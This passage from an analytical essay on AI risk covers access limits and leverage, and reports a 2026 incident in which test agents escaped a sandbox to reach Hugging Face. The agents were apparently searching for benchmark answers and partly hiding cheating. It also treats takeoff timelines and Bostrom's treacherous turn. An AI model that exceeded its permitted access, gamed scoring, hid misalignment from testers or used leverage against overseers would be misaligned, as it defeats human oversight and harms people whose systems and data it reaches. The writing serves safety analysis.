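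A more modest version of the proposal looks practical. Beren suggests keeping the exact details of tests secret even from AI systems that developers trust to help with alignment research. A company controls the documents that describe its tests and could keep them out of training data and away from its agents. This would hide which situations the company uses and what its monitors look for, but not the fact that tests exist. The model could still learn some of these details by trial and error if the company reused the same tests in training.

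### Deciding what a system can reach

Access is easier to change than knowledge, because developers can withdraw a tool without retraining the model. The *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research concentrates on access because researchers still understand too little about what systems can do and are inclined to do. It divides the decision into three parts:

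- The *deployment context* is what people use the system for and the environment in which they use it.
- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system has, such as internet access.
- *Permissions* are the authorisations that determine how it may use those affordances.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to rearrange appointments. Under the playbook, its managers would first ask whether the setting is high-stakes and what else could fail along with the agent. If the operating theatres and pharmacy rely on the same calendar, a scheduling error could delay surgery or medicine. The managers would then ask which affordances the job requires. The agent needs the calendar but perhaps not email, since a simple program could send patients a standard notice. They should consider everything that each remaining affordance makes possible, including unintended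 uses. Finally, they would limit the agent's permissions to the minimum the task needs. It might see appointment times but not medical notes, and staff might have to approve any change to an operation.

Stix and colleagues warn that a more advanced system could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. The persuasion experiments described earlier make this a reasonable worry. The hospital could reduce the risk by having someone who never talks to the agent decide whether to widen its access.

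Stix and colleagues do not expect such limits to stay tight, because companies and governments have strong incentives to put better systems into more important jobs with fewer restrictions. They think society will probably reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Society would then have to rely indefinitely on monitoring, emergency plans and limits on what systems can affect to keep a trigger from causing damage.

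### Luuk's case for limiting control and knowledge

Aguirre's proposal, described earlier, restricts systems that combine high intelligence with autonomy and generality. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts the emphasis elsewhere. Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, writes a system's real-world competence as

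competence = IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the system can carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers discovering new things and using them, the second covers following known recipes, and the third covers the direct effects of having power, such as authority over a weapon.

Read as ordinary multiplication, with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2, the formula gives a competence of 0.4. Halving intelligence reduces this to 0.35, halving knowledge reduces it to 0.3, and halving control reduces it to 0.2. But this ranking is built into the formula, because control appears in every term and intelligence in only one. The formula also treats the three quantities as separate, although an intelligent system might use its intelligence to gain knowledge and control. Luuk calls it a schematic hypothesis and deals with those gains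 in a separate chain of conditions:

- **T1.** A superintelligent system exists.
- **T2.** It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a) or lacks it (T2b).
- **T3.** If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4.** It turns knowledge into enough control for a catastrophe quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5.** Enough knowledge and control make it capable of causing a catastrophe.
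- **T6.** It misuses this capability quickly (T6a), eventually or never.

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks. A fast catastrophe follows if

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a

Filtering training data aims to make T2a false, and restricting access aims to make T4a false. Luuk argues that T3a is often false even without intervention, because new knowledge about the physical world requires experiments, which take time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. But this argument offers little reassurance about deception, because a system can work out whether someone is testing it without running physical experiments.

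Luuk tests the argument in a simulation in which an agent looks for useful ideas among many useless ones. Intelligence, β, is the chance that the agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share r of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful one is therefore

π = β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter agent is about 4.8 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9 / 0.1), however rare useful ideas become.

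In the simulated digital world, the smarter agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the other. When Luuk added ten steps that required slow outside approval, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because it wasted little time on bad ideas and so spent a larger share of its time waiting for approval. When each test took 100 times as long, as in physical experiments, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital world.

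The limit on the value of intelligence follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. The simulated agents choose among the ideas available to them, but a superintelligence might think of much better ideas or find a way to test many at once. The simulation also treats approval only as a delay, so it cannot show whether an agent could forge approval or avoid needing it. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital settings, where tests are quick and a system may be able to act as soon as it gains access. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring physical keys or approval from several people before a critical action.

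### What a machine could threaten with

Limits on access can also take away leverage, which coercion requires. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, the model had leverage only because the experimenters let it read the executive's email. The table lists four kinds of leverage and the design choices that would remove or reduce each.

| Leverage | Design choice | What could still go wrong |
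|---|---|---|
| Private data | Show the system only the records each task needs, and delete its copies afterwards | It could piece together a secret from harmless records |
| Access to computers | Isolate the system, give it short-lived passwords, and have separate people approve sensitive actions | It could find a flaw that nobody knows about |
| Biological capability | Filter its training data, and keep it away from laboratories and firms that make DNA to order | It could relearn the material or persuade a person to do the work |
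| Dependence on its services | Keep staff and a second supplier who can take over, and practise working without the system | The alternative could grow too expensive to maintain |

A threat can also work as a bluff. A system that claims to have copied a hospital's records may get its way even if it has never seen them, as long as the administrator believes it. Good access logs that the system cannot alter would help her check the claim. If they show that it never opened the files, she can ignore the threat and switch the system off.

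Dependence on a system is the hardest kind of leverage to remove because it comes from the system doing its job well, as with the tax authority described earlier. Avoiding it means paying for staff and equipment that look wasteful in every year when nothing goes wrong.

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model may have crossed one. O'Brien and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic had tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. They also report that OpenAI had decided, as a precaution, to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Such thresholds mostly measure how much a model would help a person, for example by explaining how to grow a pathogen, and not whether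 it could carry out a threat of its own, which in that case would also require a laboratory.

The distinction matters less for computer security, because a system with the right skills and a network connection can carry out an attack itself. In 2026, evidence for this came from real break-ins as well as test scores.

### When AI agents reached real systems

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach traces it to May, when agents in its research environment began using shared internal software to communicate with each other. In early July, agents compromised that software and caused an outage. Later that month, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models, mostly the unreleased one, exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in the same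 software to reach the internet and then Hugging Face.

The models seem to have broken in to get a better test score. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Financiarul's later article *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays a report that the agents attacked partly to hide that they had cheated. If that is right, the breach involved deception as well as unauthorized access, though the aim was still a better score.

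OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Its report says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and that security controls need to be independent of one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so they did not cover the events in May.

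California has since sued OpenAI. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and that OpenAI ignored warning signs. It also alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 cases during testing, but made only 27 of them public. No court has yet tested these claims. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its models or other software.

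Hugging Face was one of several targets that year. Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation, and AI agents also got into an Australian Medicare portal. Financiarul, citing Fortune, reports more than 100 such incidents involving agents from several leading companies, with targets that included American government websites.

Filtering could not have prevented the July breach without defeating the purpose of the test, because OpenAI was measuring the skills that a filter would have removed. The decisive failure was in limiting the models' access. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but it gave them shared software without foreseeing its other uses. The playbook's advice to consider every action an affordance makes possible applies directly here, though even a careful review might have missed an unknown flaw. An independent monitor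 would have had a better chance of stopping the breach, because it could have reacted to what the agents were doing without knowing how they had got out. The agents obtained customers' data, but the published accounts describe no attempt to threaten anyone with it.

### Routes that nobody thought of

Designers can close only the routes they think of, and a superintelligence would be better at finding them. Luuk considers a strong version of this objection, in which every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority and a superintelligence will always find it. Luuk concedes that if this were true, restricting control would ultimately be futile and only alignment could help. But to exploit a flaw, the superintelligence must also have the necessary information and access, and must finish before people respond. Whether it can depends on how people have built the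 particular system it is attacking.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that blocking an essential step in a pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but that designers can claim little about the overall risk until someone has examined the alternative pathways and the weaknesses they share.

Closing only some routes to power can still remove a system's reason to try any of them. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, and the system could try them all before anyone stopped it. Its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If designers close seven routes, the chance falls to about 27%. In the inequality based on Carlsmith's account, let S = 100 for success, F = 0 for failure, I = 10 for the system's aversion to the acts involved and N = 40 for its best peaceful option. An attempt then makes sense only if the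 chance of success exceeds 50%. Closing the seven routes brings the chance below that threshold, even though three routes remain open and the designers may not know what they are.

This works only if failure costs the system something. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the scoring of OpenAI's July test with two co-authors, according to Financiarul. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. In the inequality, F then equals N, and the condition for an attempt becomes

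p × (S − N) > I

An agent with no aversion to cheating would gain from trying it, however small the chance of success. Closing routes would make it succeed less often but would not discourage it. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one reason for what happened. Developers who restrict access therefore also need to make sure that a caught attempt leaves the system worse off than an honest failure would.

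The calculation also depends on how good the system is at finding flaws. If a more capable successor had a 50% chance on each of the three remaining routes, its chance of succeeding on at least one would be about 88%, and trying would make sense again. To remove the reason to try, the designers would have to close two of the three routes, which would lower the chance to 50%, or make each one much harder.

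## The argument that every path to superintelligence passes through stages open to intervention

A safeguard has to be in place before a system is strong enough to defeat it. Developers can filter a model's training data, limit its access or train it to be honest only while they control it and can correct their own mistakes. Many people who work on AI expect to have that chance, because they doubt that anyone will get from today's models to a superintelligence in one step. Their reasoning, the stages argument, needs six premises:

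1. Every route to superintelligence passes through weaker systems.
2. At least one of these stages lasts long enough for people to act.
3. During that stage, people can recognise that a condition for deception or coercion is forming.
4. A design choice exists that would block the condition.
5. People make that choice.
6. The block still holds when systems become far more capable.

If all six are true, no superintelligence can take power by a route that depends on the blocked condition.

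Premises 1, 2 and 4 establish only that prevention is possible. They imply that there will be a weaker system, enough time, and a design choice that works on that system. Engineers can usually save a rusting steel bridge, because it rusts for years before it collapses and they know how to repair rust. But somebody still has to inspect the bridge and pay for the work, and the repair has to last under heavier traffic. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given the premises it depends on, the chance that prevention is possible is about 73% and the chance that it happens is about 53%.

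The premises also have to be true of the same stage. Suppose developers have two years in which they could easily stop a model from learning to hide its plans, but the model shows no sign of hiding anything until the last month. That leaves them at most a month to act on the evidence. They could take precautions from the start without waiting for evidence, but then many of those precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

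### Building each stage with the last

Steve Omohundro, who helped to develop the argument from instrumental convergence, wants people to create the stages deliberately. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) argues that designing good defences against powerful autonomous systems will probably require powerful autonomous systems. He compares this problem to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is finished. Ancient builders therefore laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it at the end. In his plan, a series of limited systems that engineers have proved safe serves as the wooden form.

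Omohundro gives the sequence in a set of slides:

1. Engineers build a limited system, S₁, with proven safety properties, on ordinary hardware.
2. They use S₁ to work out what people value, what rules should govern advanced AI, and how to detect and stop dangerous systems.
3. They use S₁ to design new hardware that makes proofs easier.
4. They use S₁ to design S₂, which has fewer restrictions but stronger guarantees.
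5. They use S₂ to design S₃, and so on.

The proofs would show, for example, that a program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and improves itself only in permitted ways. They would also have to cover any program it starts.

This plan would make premises 1 and 2 true by construction. The builders decide when to move on, so each stage lasts as long as the next proof takes. Omohundro's journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* promises "a high confidence of safety at each stage", but small risks can still add up across stages. If each of ten steps had an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved with each step, the total would stay below 2% for any number of steps. The plan therefore depends on the guarantees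 improving at least as fast as the systems become dangerous.

Omohundro points out that a proof is only as good as its model of the hardware and surroundings, and that engineers did not design today's hardware with such proofs in mind. The leading models of 2026 are a further problem because their behaviour comes from billions of trained weights, and as Aguirre concedes, engineers can currently write such proofs only for short programs and simple properties. The plan also binds only the people who follow it. Omohundro wants the finished infrastructure to detect harmful systems early, preferably before anyone uses them, and accepts that this suggests pervasive surveillance. He hopes that intelligent systems could watch for precisely defined dangers while provably keeping everything else private.

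### Earning trust in minor roles

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the stages will arise without such a plan, because organisations don't give important work to untested machines. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hypothetical robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

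They support this with the history of other technologies. Developers of self-driving cars improved them by collecting data on the road, but could expand testing only as far as safety allowed, which took more than two decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. Generative AI seems to be spreading faster, since 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

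One of their examples shows that a system can also pass its early tests and fail later. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The gradual process worked in the sense that people discovered the error, but only after hospitals had begun to rely on the tool.

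Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They reject sudden takeoff and doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence is coherent. They recognise that a system might behave well in minor roles to get major ones, but treat this as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, and that better AI will help developers detect deception as well as making deception easier.

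Their argument is strongest for customers such as hospitals and airlines, which face regulators and lawsuits. It is weaker for the companies that build AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test and had not been promoted to a larger role. Adoption has also been very fast in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside laboratories matters little. But if internal use is itself a consequential deployment, AI may not stay in minor roles at these companies for long.

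### Continuity in what developers put in

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, bases its safety plans on a more technical version of this argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that match at least the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities increase fairly smoothly and predictably, without large sudden jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase.

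This assumption lets developers prepare for the next generation of models without preparing for every possible one. For most technologies, the plan favours releasing a product in stages, watching for harm and then fixing it. That approach is unacceptable when the first harm could be a catastrophe, but precautions based on little evidence can also backfire. If capabilities rise smoothly, developers can forecast which dangers are close and build defences shortly before they need them. For instance, they could strengthen the isolated environments in which models run before any model can copy its own weights out of the company.

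DeepMind's plan can tolerate surprises that stay within three limits:

- **Size:** no model goes from completely unable to reliably able to do a task in one jump.
- **Frequency:** surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable cost.
- **Generality:** a sudden gain affects a narrow ability, so that other weaknesses still prevent the model from carrying out a complex plan.

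The history of other technologies supports this expectation. A historical search found that inventions rarely achieved more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one leap, though several did. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many parts, and after a breakthrough in one part, the others usually still limit overall progress. Evidence from AI also supports the expectation. In one study that DeepMind cites, researchers predicted models' average score on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from experiments that used a twentieth of the computing power.

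Performance on individual tasks is less regular, partly because of how people score them. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it gets every step right. The table shows how the model's score changes as it steadily improves at each step.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can look useless at a task for a long time and then suddenly look competent. Some researchers conclude that most apparent jumps are artefacts of scoring. But as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges, the score that jumps is often the one that matters, because a half-finished task may be worth nothing. Similarly, a system attempting takeover must meet every condition on its route at once, so its chance of success could rise steeply even if its ability to meet each condition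 improved gradually.

### A smooth measure and an abrupt one

Two well-known measures give different pictures of the same progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that progress sped up by about 90% after April 2024 and has since run at roughly 14 or 15 points a year.

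ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its usual pace, Epoch's index would have risen by only about seven points in those six months.

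Both measures are valid. Epoch's index averages over so many skills that a leap in one hardly moves it, while ARC-AGI-3 focuses on a kind of problem that models had been very bad at. By DeepMind's standards, the leap was large but fairly narrow. There was a visible intermediate step when Opus 5 scored 30%, but that was less than two months before Astra's result. Someone who followed only the index would have had little warning that models were about to become good at unfamiliar environments.

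Astra's result also shows that a jump can happen without a new model. On the same day, it scored 63% with the foundation's standard surrounding software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material available to it as it works. DeepMind's plan calls this kind of change potentially destabilising when outsiders discover it, because users could suddenly get much more out of a model that had passed its safety tests without the change.

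Given these results, premise 1, that every route passes through weaker systems, is close to certain in its weakest form. Even a single training run passes through weaker versions of the network, but those versions don't help if they last only days and nobody studies them. The premise is less certain in its useful form, that people will live with the weaker system before the stronger one arrives. A company might keep several generations of models to itself. A latecomer that stole a leading model's weights would skip the stages the original developer went through. A new method of building AI could also start from a much higher level, and DeepMind says it would have to rethink its approach if that happened.

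Superintelligence might also arise without any single system improving. Bostrom counted a large network of human-level systems as a possible superintelligence. If a company could suddenly run a thousand times as many copies of a capable model, the group might be able to do things that nobody had seen a smaller group do. Testing one copy would reveal little about these abilities.

### When AI does the research

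Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a gradual takeoff this takes years, so people work alongside human-level systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. They can study how those systems fail, use them for safety research, and see how much is at stake. In a sudden takeoff the change takes months or less. The weaker systems still exist, but premise 2, that some stage lasts long enough for people to intervene, may be false.

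AI research by AI could turn a gradual takeoff into a sudden one. Better models would find better training methods, which would produce better models. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1959 and expected "only a very short transition period" between having no really capable machines and having many outstanding ones. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use "intelligence explosion" for the rapid increase in capabilities that might follow. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They study a less extreme possibility they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

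Automating research would not be enough to cause this, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

*Efficiency* here is how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is how fast efficiency grows compared with the effort that goes into improving it. Cunningham and colleagues set this to 1, because efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. The middle factor, x, is the one that nobody has measured properly, so they work out how large it would have to be:

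1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers think the staff probably overestimated the gain. If it were twofold, the figure would be about 4% per point.

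But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. Suppose the first eight points made researchers only 10% more productive and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last eight points would then have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore mild evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, and little evidence about how soon it might. AI companies could improve the estimate by publishing how much of their research spending goes to running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

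If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency would allow a company to run twice as many AI researchers, so the last two factors would multiply to one. Whether progress sped up or fizzled out would then depend on whether the return to research was above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' value is exactly 1. DeepMind's plan cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, and a typical value somewhat above 1 in other areas of software, though the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore doesn't settle which would happen. This calculation also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which would slow progress, and purchases of new chips, which would speed it up.

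### From three years of progress in one to a much larger jump

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) nevertheless try to estimate how large a jump full automation would bring. They give a probability of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A "year of progress" means what AI has recently gained in a year from software and computing power together.

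Similarly, the philosopher William MacAskill's best guess is that AI will make three to five years of progress in one year once it fully automates AI research. He puts the probability of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, three to five years of progress is 42 to 70 points, and the lower figure is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A stage that would have lasted four months at the earlier pace would last three and a half to six weeks.

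The case for a much faster jump rests on how much software might improve. Davidson and Houlden describe Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold gain in software could do. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, imagines a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers as good as the best human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It could end up with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person, without buying more chips. Davidson and Houlden call their own model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted that their uncertainty about the limits of software should have been wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

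Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that progress in finding better designs may be uneven. One discovery could lead to a series of others, and a system that improves its own ability to make discoveries would make them faster and faster. On this view, the slow progress of human researchers is weak evidence of how fast the AI systems that succeed them would progress.

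Several obstacles could slow this down. An AI researcher still has to test ideas, and thinking faster does not shorten a test that occupies 10,000 chips for a week. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the easiest improvements to run out, and point to shortages of data, money and public support. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

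They also think acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and software. A system could then become superhuman at programming while remaining mediocre at running a business. This would delay superintelligence in the full sense, but not necessarily the danger. Finding software flaws is one of the tasks a computer can check quickly, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a system can gain access to by finding them.

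DeepMind's assumption of continuity is compatible even with a sudden takeoff, because it relates capabilities to research effort rather than to time. If AI does the research, research effort grows explosively, and capabilities can rise smoothly relative to that effort while leaping from one month to the next. But people still need days and months to act. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, they argue, the effect is the same as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

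DeepMind proposes speeding up safety work as well, by eventually giving AI most of the intellectual labour. Safety research would then grow along with capabilities, and a six-week stage might allow for years' worth of research. As in Omohundro's scaffolding, each generation would help make the next one safe, but without the proofs. Premise 2 would then depend on whether people could trust the systems doing the work and check the results quickly enough.

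### Counting the months

A rough calculation gives a sense of how long the window might be. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, at a 50% success rate. Suppose the window closes when a model can complete tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The number of doublings between the two is

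log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic put it at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The table shows what each rate implies. The last row adds acceleration, with each doubling taking a fifth less time than the one before.

| Doubling time | Whole window | Last doubling |
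|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 20 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | about 28 months | 4 months |
| 196 days | about 45 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 months at first, then a fifth less each time | about 16 months | 1 month |

The figures illustrate how sensitive the window is to the rate of progress, but they do not forecast when it will close. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is only a lower bound. Newer models have also appeared since, so part of the window may already be gone. The calculation extends the trend far beyond the measured range, and METR lowered some of its recent values by up to 20% in March 2026 after correcting its method.

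The end point is just as uncertain. A system that finishes year-long software projects half the time might not be superintelligent, and it might fail at a takeover that required it to succeed at every step. But a system could be dangerous well before it could handle 2,000-hour projects if it had enough access and a short route to power. The rate of progress may not stay steady either. AI research by AI could shorten the doubling time, as in the last row of the table, and shortages of chips or electricity could lengthen it.

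Acceleration shortens the later doublings most. Compared with a constant four months per doubling, the accelerating case shortens the whole window by less than half but the last doubling by about three-quarters. Systems in that final period would be the most like the ones developers are worried about, and the most informative to study. If each doubling continued to take a fifth less time than the one before, even an unlimited number of them would fit into 20 months. In this mathematical sense, an explosion reaches infinity in finite time, although physical limits would intervene first.

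Whether a window is long enough depends on what people need to do in it. A company can withdraw a model's internet access within hours, so even a month would be enough. Removing a subject from the training data means repeating pre-training, which takes weeks or months and might not fit into the last doubling on any row but the third. A new design such as Scientist AI, or hardware built for Omohundro's proofs, would probably take years. Work on the slowest design choices therefore has to begin before the systems that would show whether they are needed exist.

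## Whether developers can recognise a dangerous stage

Premise 3 of the stages argument is that people can recognise a condition for deception or coercion while it is forming. If nobody notices the condition, a long window is of little use. This premise may be the hardest to establish, because one of the conditions is lasting concealment, and a system that meets it is by definition difficult to recognise.

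### The dilemma of early control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

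Developers cannot measure a condition that has not yet formed. No test of a chatbot that forgets every conversation can show whether it would stick to a secret plan for months. Once a company adds long-term memory, testers can start looking for such plans, but by then customers may have built their work around the memory. AI also adds a difficulty that the royal commission did not face with cars, because a model may get better at hiding its effects as it becomes more capable.

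The dilemma is milder for leverage and access than for aims and skill at concealment. Leverage and access depend largely on which files, accounts and networks a company has connected to a system, and its own records should show that before anyone tests the model. Those records can be incomplete, though. In the July breach, OpenAI's models reached places the company had never meant to open to them. Aims and skill at concealment don't appear in such records at all, because they form inside the weights during training.

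Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. Collingridge's answer was to accept that foresight is poor and favour decisions that are easy to reverse. A company following his advice might still give its model a memory, but would keep it in a file that staff can read and delete rather than in weights that change with use.

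### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a reason to think that even patient observation could mislead developers. His argument concerns a misaligned system that understands its own situation:

1. While the system is weak, its developers can retrain it or switch it off.
2. Either would stop it from achieving its goal.
3. Bad behaviour would alert the developers, while good behaviour earns the system more trust and more access.
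4. The system therefore does best by behaving as an aligned system would.
5. As it becomes more capable, it understands better what the developers want to see, so its behaviour *improves*.
6. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, good behaviour no longer serves its goal, and it acts on that goal openly.

Bostrom calls the last step the treacherous turn. The system's goal stays the same throughout, and only its chance of success changes.

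Until that step, developers would expect good behaviour from both aligned and misaligned systems. By the odds rule used earlier for honesty tests, passing a safety test that either kind would pass 99% of the time therefore doesn't change the odds that a model is aligned. A developer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of alignment still has odds of 4 to 1 after one pass or a hundred. An improving record would not help either, because improvement is expected under step 5 as well as from successful training.

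Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no deception. A system might have the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this best by working hard and being helpful. When it becomes powerful enough, it finds a surer method, such as implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. A perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong with the early system, because it did not yet have a plan to hide. To recognise the danger, its developers would have had to predict what it would do with options it did not yet have.

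### Why early systems might give themselves away

The usual reply is that concealment takes skill, and the first systems to attempt it will not do it very well. They will misjudge which messages people read, contradict themselves or act too soon. If a misaligned model slipped in one test out of a hundred and an aligned model never did, the misaligned model would have a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean record would then raise the developer's odds that the model was aligned from 4:1 to about 82:1, and a single slip would show that it was misaligned.

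Tests that resemble one another are less informative. If a misaligned model has a 30% chance of having learned to recognise all the tests, and always passes when it has, its chance of passing all 300 rises to about 33%. A clean record then raises the odds that the model is aligned only to 12 to 1.

The reply also assumes that the motive to deceive appears before the skill, leaving people enough time to catch the mistakes. That order is doubtful for language models, which are pre-trained on text about liars and spies and could be competent deceivers before later training gives them any lasting aims. Developers also have to notice a slip, recognise it as a sign of misalignment rather than an ordinary bug, and remove its cause. Training the model not to make that particular slip may only make it better at concealment.

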